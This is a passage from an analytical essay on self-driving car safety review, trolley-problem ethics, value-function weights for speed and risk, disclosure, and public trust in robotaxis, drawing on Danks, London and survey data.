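The trade-off can be written as a rough inequality. Suppose an update prevents f incidents a week and the review takes w weeks. Suppose also that the review has a probability q of catching a new fault that would otherwise cause g incidents a week for t weeks. The review prevents more incidents than it causes if

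q × g × t > f × w

Delaying an urgent fix can cause a lot of harm, so its review has to be short. Expanding to a new place corrects no known fault, so delaying it causes no harm unless the cars would replace more dangerous human drivers there. This suggests quick checks for repairs and longer ones for expansion.

A company can also reduce f without waiting for new software, by keeping its cars away from the hazard. On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car detected floodwater on a road with a 40 mph limit and drove on at reduced speed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company changed its weather controls and maps that day so that its cars would avoid such roads, then began work on a permanent fix. In 2017 Danks and London had listed restricting a system's scope as one remedy for bias. School districts in Austin and Atlanta urged Waymo to accept a similar restriction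 by not offering rides at pickup and drop-off times. Restrictions also have a drawback, since some passengers will travel with human drivers instead. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so it can't be used to tell whether the freeway ban will increase or reduce injuries.

### Review in proportion to the change

London and Danks wrote that when engineers correct a fault during confirmatory testing, further transitional or confirmatory testing will "often" be necessary to check the correction. They did not require every change to go back through every stage, but they also did not say which changes could receive a lighter review or how long a review should take.

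One way to fill the gap would be to match the review to what a change could affect, though this goes beyond their paper. A company could restrict its cars at once and tell the regulator afterwards. It could install an urgent repair after testing it on the known fault and related situations, and then report the results. A change to a shared component such as prediction would need a much wider set of tests, and a move to a new kind of road would need supervised driving there first. The number of lines of code changed would be a poor guide to how much review is needed, as the school bus fault showed.

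Releasing an update to a few cars first would help, but not enough to catch rare faults reliably. Waymo's fleet of about 3,000 cars received 12 citations, or roughly one a week for every 1,800 cars. At that rate, a week's trial of 100 cars would have had only about a 5% chance of producing one. Closer monitoring would catch more, because citations miss some incidents. Even so, testers would learn more by repeatedly putting the car in front of a stopped school bus, the kind of planned testing London and Danks wanted.

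Someone also has to judge how much of the car's behaviour a change could affect. The company knows its software best but has an interest in calling a change minor. The regulator London and Danks wanted could check the company's judgement against its data, but they did not explain how the regulator could keep up with regular releases from several companies.

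## The trolley problem, everyday design choices and public trust

People tend to explain a self-driving car's behaviour as if a person were at the wheel. In his 2017 essay on trust, Danks warned that such explanations can go badly wrong, because the car has no human-like beliefs or desires. The trolley problem, the best-known debate about the ethics of these cars, rests on a similar mistake, because it pictures the car as a driver who decides whom to kill in the last second before a crash.

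### The trolley problem

In the usual trolley case, a runaway trolley is heading for five workers, and a bystander can pull a switch that sends it down a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think the bystander may pull the switch. In a second case, the only way to save the five is to push a heavy person off a bridge into the trolley's path, and most people think that is wrong. Each choice kills one person and saves five, so philosophers use the two cases to ask what matters morally besides the number of deaths.

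The philosopher Philippa Foot published the first such cases in 1967 to ask why people accept pulling the switch but condemn a doctor who kills one patient to save five with the organs. She did not mean them as advice for drivers, as the law professor William Widen points out in Koopman, Kuipers and colleagues' roundtable *Ethics, Safety, and Autonomous Vehicles* (2021). Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology adapted the cases to cars in an online poll, the Moral Machine. They asked millions of people whom a car should hit when it can't avoid everyone, for example an old person or a young one.

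Danks told GeekWire in 2018 that the more important ethical problems arise without "extreme weird cases". The car only follows its value function, whose weights people set long before it meets any particular pedestrian. "For it to go one block, you have had to solve this," Danks said. The designers' moral decision therefore affects every drive, and the car doesn't make a new one when a crash is coming.

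Heather Roff, who has written with Danks about trust in autonomous weapons, made a fuller case in her Brookings paper. A car makes a stream of decisions based only on probabilities, whereas a bystander at a switch makes one decision and knows exactly what will follow. To get a learning system to handle trolley cases, engineers would have to train it on hundreds or thousands of them, and would first have to specify the right answers, which philosophers still disagree about.

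Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the roundtable, added that learner drivers already know a better answer, which is to slow down on a narrow street where something might suddenly block the way. Good drivers recognise the earlier moment when they can still avoid the dilemma, and Kuipers wants developers to give cars the same skill.

### Choosing a speed

Danks's speeding example, with a limit of 25 mph, traffic at 45 and a safest speed of about 40, looks like a choice between two speeds. If the car can choose any speed from 25 mph upwards, the answer becomes a sliding scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at speed v

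collision risk = 1 + 2 × ((40 − v) / 15)²

lawbreaking = (v − 25) / 15

Collision risk is then 3 units at 25 mph and falls to 1 unit at 40, while lawbreaking rises from 0 to 1. If the designer gives collision risk the weight a and lawbreaking the weight c, the total cost is lowest at

v = 40 − 3.75 × (c / a)

and the car never needs to go below the limit:

| Weight on legality divided by weight on safety (c / a) | Chosen speed (mph) |
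| --- | --- |
| 0 | 40 |
| 1 | 36 |
| 2 | 32.5 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 or more | 25 |

The form of the function matters as well as the weights. Under the formula above, driving at 30 mph incurs a smaller penalty than driving at 40. If the designer instead sets the penalty at one full unit for any speed over the limit, the compromise speeds disappear and the car drives at either 25 or 40. This choice, which an engineer might regard as a technical detail, determines whether a small breach of the law counts as much as a large one.

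Danks's example also leaves open whose safety is at stake. The safest speed for a car in fast traffic may not be the safest for someone crossing the street, who is more likely to die if a car hits them at 40 mph than at 25. Suppose the designer adds a weight d for harm to pedestrians, and this harm rises with speed in the same way as lawbreaking. The best speed becomes

v = 40 − 3.75 × ((c + d) / a)

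A car that gives legality twice the weight of collision risk, and gives no weight to pedestrians, will drive at 32.5 mph. A car that gives pedestrians twice the weight of collision risk, and gives no weight to legality, will drive at the same speed, so an observer could not tell the two apart. On a similar road with no pedestrians, the first car would stay at 32.5 mph and the second would speed up to 40 mph.

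### In defence of trolley cases

The Brookings paper reports the philosopher Patrick Lin's defense of trolley cases as a way to test assumptions. They isolate questions such as whether numbers matter and whether killing is worse than letting die. Lin adds that programmers have time to get the answer right and so bear more responsibility for a bad outcome. This reverses Danks's point, because people who set the weights months in advance choose more deliberately than any bystander at a switch and have less excuse for not thinking about who will get hurt.

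The weights also distribute risk when nobody crashes. When a car passes a cyclist while a lorry approaches in the other lane, moving towards the lorry puts the passengers at more risk and the cyclist at less, while moving towards the cyclist does the reverse. If a small shift in position transfers a one-in-ten-million chance of serious injury from the passengers to the cyclist, the change is negligible on a single trip. Over 100 million such passes, though, it would mean about ten more cyclists and ten fewer passengers seriously injured. This choice is hard to notice in ordinary driving because each difference is so small, but it becomes obvious in an extreme case where the car must hit one party or the other.

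Some of these choices may soon be technically possible. Widen described a demonstration at Georgia Tech in which the system identified pedestrians and its operator could give any individual any risk weight. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon, doubted that this would work on real roads. He said that if cars protected hospital staff by recognising their scrubs, other people would start wearing scrubs. In 2017, a German ethics commission had already condemned assigning risk by personal features such as age and gender. That rule answers a trolley question, and it also applies to the routine planning of cars that never face a dilemma.

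Much of Danks's objection is right. The car does not face a dilemma as a person would, and a poll about imaginary crashes is a poor guide to how it should drive. Designers can also prevent more harm by getting speeds and following distances right than by ranking victims. But how harm is distributed is still a design choice, and Danks's own speed example involves that choice as soon as a pedestrian is present. Trolley cases are therefore useful for checking how a design weighs harm to different people, even though they are a bad model of driving.

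### What companies could disclose

Danks wanted companies to be open about these choices. He told GeekWire that Uber could keep its source code secret and still publish the factors that go into its value function. He compared the designer to a restaurant owner writing a menu. The arrangement of the dishes influences what customers order, and since there has to be a menu, the owner may as well arrange it sensibly. He thought it "probably utopian" to expect many companies to do the equivalent without some pressure from regulators.

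A list of factors would be a modest start. It would show whether a car considers harm to pedestrians separately from other collisions, but not how much weight each factor gets. Two companies could publish the same list, yet one's cars could drive at 29 mph and the other's at 36 mph on the same street. The weights may not exist in a publishable form because, as Koopman warned at the roundtable, machine learning can leave the designers' intentions implicit in what the system has learned. A regulator could instead test the car's behaviour directly, changing one thing at a time, for instance by running it down the same street with and without pedestrians.

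Companies have often resisted sharing much less sensitive information. According to the University of Manchester's *A future for autonomous vehicles in the UK* (2024), American robotaxi firms refused to share some operational data, citing commercial confidentiality. Temple University's *Rules of the Road* describes federal changes that let companies withhold certain details of a crash, including whether the car was in conditions it was designed for and what type of software it was running. Both details are part of what London and Danks call the AV ensemble.

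### Two kinds of trust

In his 2017 essay, Danks distinguished trust based on predictability from trust based on understanding. He trusts his computer because he knows what it will do, including when it will break down, and he stops trusting it when it surprises him. His wife can surprise him without losing his trust because he understands her beliefs, values and personality.

Autonomy weakens trust that is based on predictability, because engineers build autonomous systems partly to find good actions nobody expected. Danks's example was AlphaGo, a program that won a game against the Go champion Lee Sedol partly through a move no human player would have made. He argued that strong trust based on predictability alone may be possible only for automated rather than autonomous systems.

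Trust from understanding is also difficult, because people work out each other's motives by assuming that others reason roughly as they do, and a self-driving car may not. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road slows down because a child may be chasing it. A passenger in a self-driving car expects the car to do the same, but the car might detect only an obstacle and swerve round it without slowing. Someone who had watched it avoid many obstacles could easily conclude that it was prepared for a child to follow the ball. Danks inferred that people cannot gain this kind of trust simply by watching the car drive.

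Koopman's team found a real case of this kind in a widely used computer vision system, which failed to detect people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests through long stretches of slightly noisy video. Road workers wear yellow because human drivers notice it, but it made people harder for this system to detect. The finding shows that a reasonable person can be very wrong about what a machine will detect, though it concerns only one vision system and doesn't show that any robotaxi has the same fault.

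One solution Danks considered was for customers to insist on cars with human-like psychological features, so that passengers could interpret them correctly. He thought this would require a massive change in research, since machine learning had made much of its progress by dropping the requirement that systems work the way people do.

His account of predictability may set a higher standard than passengers need. Someone on a bus does not predict when the driver will brake, only that the bus will arrive safely. Passengers could trust a self-driving car in the same way if it reliably got them there safely, even when its individual moves surprised them.

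### Explainable and trustworthy AI

By 2018 Danks was arguing that the movement for explainable AI had "a bit of a missed target". He told GeekWire that people should want trustworthy AI, and that explanation was only one way to achieve it. HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, can explain why it will not open the pod bay doors, but nobody should trust it. Danks does trust his own car, although he does not understand how it works.

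The car is the weaker of his two examples. People trust an ordinary car because it is predictable, and he had argued in his essay that a self-driving car cannot gain much trust that way. HAL is the more useful example because its explanation would reveal that its priorities conflict with the crew's. A self-driving car's priorities may likewise be the important thing to know about it, and a passenger could know them without being able to follow the software.

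Danks developed this idea in later talks. In the abstract of his 2019 talk at AIES, a conference on AI and ethics, he argued that there are several kinds of trustworthiness, depending on a person's goals and how they use the system. In *Trust, AI, and (Societal) Values*, Danks (2021) gave a central role to the values of the person doing the trusting. On the 25 mph street, a passenger who is late for a flight and a parent whose child walks to school may reasonably want different weights, so the same car could deserve one's trust but not the other's.

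### Riders and non-riders

Most Americans remain wary of self-driving cars. Around the time of Danks's essay, three-quarters of US drivers told AAA, a motoring organisation, that they would be afraid to ride in one, according to the Augusta Free Press' *American drivers conflicted about self-driving cars*. By 2025 the figure was six in ten, and 13% said they would trust one, according to AAA's *For many Americans, concept of self-driving is cause for concern*. Few people have any experience of them. *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026) reports a share close to the one in fourteen that Batur and Pendyala found among 8,567 adults.

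In February 2026 the Pew Research Center found that 40% of people who had ridden in a driverless car would be extremely or very comfortable riding in one, compared with 5% of people who had not. The 40% figure is imprecise because only about 250 of the 5,119 respondents can have been riders. JD Power (2024), a market research firm, found a similar gap in confidence, with 76% for robotaxi riders and 20% for members of the general public who had not ridden.

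Some of this gap exists before anyone gets into a car, because riders choose to ride. YipitData, which analyses electronic receipts, found that people who started using Waymo in late 2025 had already been taking 72% more Uber trips than those who did not. ITS Digest reported that in JD Power's 2023 survey, 47% of riders said they gained trust during a ride and 51% said they kept the high level of trust they already had. If about half of riders were confident beforehand, compared with 20% of other people, self-selection would explain roughly 30 of the 56 points in the 2024 gap. This estimate is rough because it mixes two surveys and relies on riders' memories of how they felt. Researchers could properly measure the effect of riding on trust by giving free rides to a random sample of people and questioning them before and after.

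Living near the cars seems to raise confidence less than riding in them. In JD Power's 2024 results, confidence was 34% among non-riders in cities with robotaxis. In San Francisco, which has had the cars for years, 42% of voters in a newspaper poll called them a good thing and 18% reacted negatively, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents really think about Waymo cars*. Residents of Los Angeles County were warier. Only 5% of those surveyed in 2026 had recently used a driverless ride service, and most remained sceptical about safety, according to MyNewsLA's *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026).

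Factual knowledge has not raised confidence either. Pavlov reported in *Self-driving cars are clearer than ever, but Americans still won't get in* that the share of Americans who could correctly define full automation rose from 43% to 58% in two years, while JD Power's confidence index did not move. This is a weak test of Danks's view, because someone can know the definition and still not know why a car swerved.

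Attitudes to trains fit Danks's argument better. The AAA Foundation's *Trends in U.S. Drivers' Perceptions and Attitudes Toward Vehicle Automation, 2019–2025* (2026) found that drivers became more comfortable with fully automated trains and subways over those years, but less comfortable with robotaxis and self-driving private cars. They also came to trust driver-assistance systems more. A train on a fixed track is far more predictable than a car in traffic, and a driver-assistance system leaves a person to judge the situation. But news of robotaxi accidents could have produced the same pattern.

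People may also use a service without thinking well of it. YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* found that Americans' impression of Waymo worsened in 2026 while more of them considered using it. Waymo was giving about 450,000 rides a week by December 2025, and Fortune put the figure at more than half a million in November 2026. In another YouGov poll, 78% of Americans said they would pick a human driver if price and convenience were equal. Ridership is therefore poor evidence of trust, since a lower fare or a shorter wait could win a passenger.

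Familiarity probably does build some trust without understanding, at least in people willing to try a ride. Passengers never see the value function, yet nearly half of JD Power's riders said they gained trust. This counts against a strict reading of Danks's essay, in which people must know why the car acts as it does to trust it. Riders' trust seems to come more from predictability, because they learn how the car usually behaves on ordinary streets, though they learn little about what it will do at a closed freeway lane.

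Passengers also cannot learn from their own rides whether the car is safe. For someone who has made a hundred trips of five miles each, the chance that their car was in an injury crash is about 0.03% at Waymo's overall rate and about 0.19% at the human benchmark rate. In both cases more than 99.8% of such passengers would have had no injury crash, so to nearly all of them a car more than five times as dangerous would have seemed just as safe.

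### Trust through a regulator

A regulator can see evidence that passengers don't have. London and Danks argued that their system would increase trust because it would reveal "roughly, why an AV performs as it does", at least to people who represent the public interest. This helps reconcile Danks's essay with his later interview, because the person who has to understand the car need not be the passenger, just as patients rely on medicines that other people have examined.

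The arrangement works only if the public trusts the regulator, and companies have reasons to seek public trust without a regulator. *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation and Trust*, an article critical of the industry, argues that companies cultivate this trust as part of a strategy to manage testing and deployment themselves. If the strategy succeeds, people could trust cars that have had no independent examination. Many people seem to want outside checks. Ardary (2026) reported in *Poll* that Texans surveyed in June 2026 supported self-driving vehicles but wanted stronger safety standards and more accountability from companies.

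Oversight could also make people more nervous, at least at first. When California barred Waymo from its freeways, passengers gained a better reason to rely on the state's permission for the cars to drive elsewhere, but they also learned that the cars had a dangerous fault. Researchers could measure which effect is larger by surveying the same people before and after such a decision.
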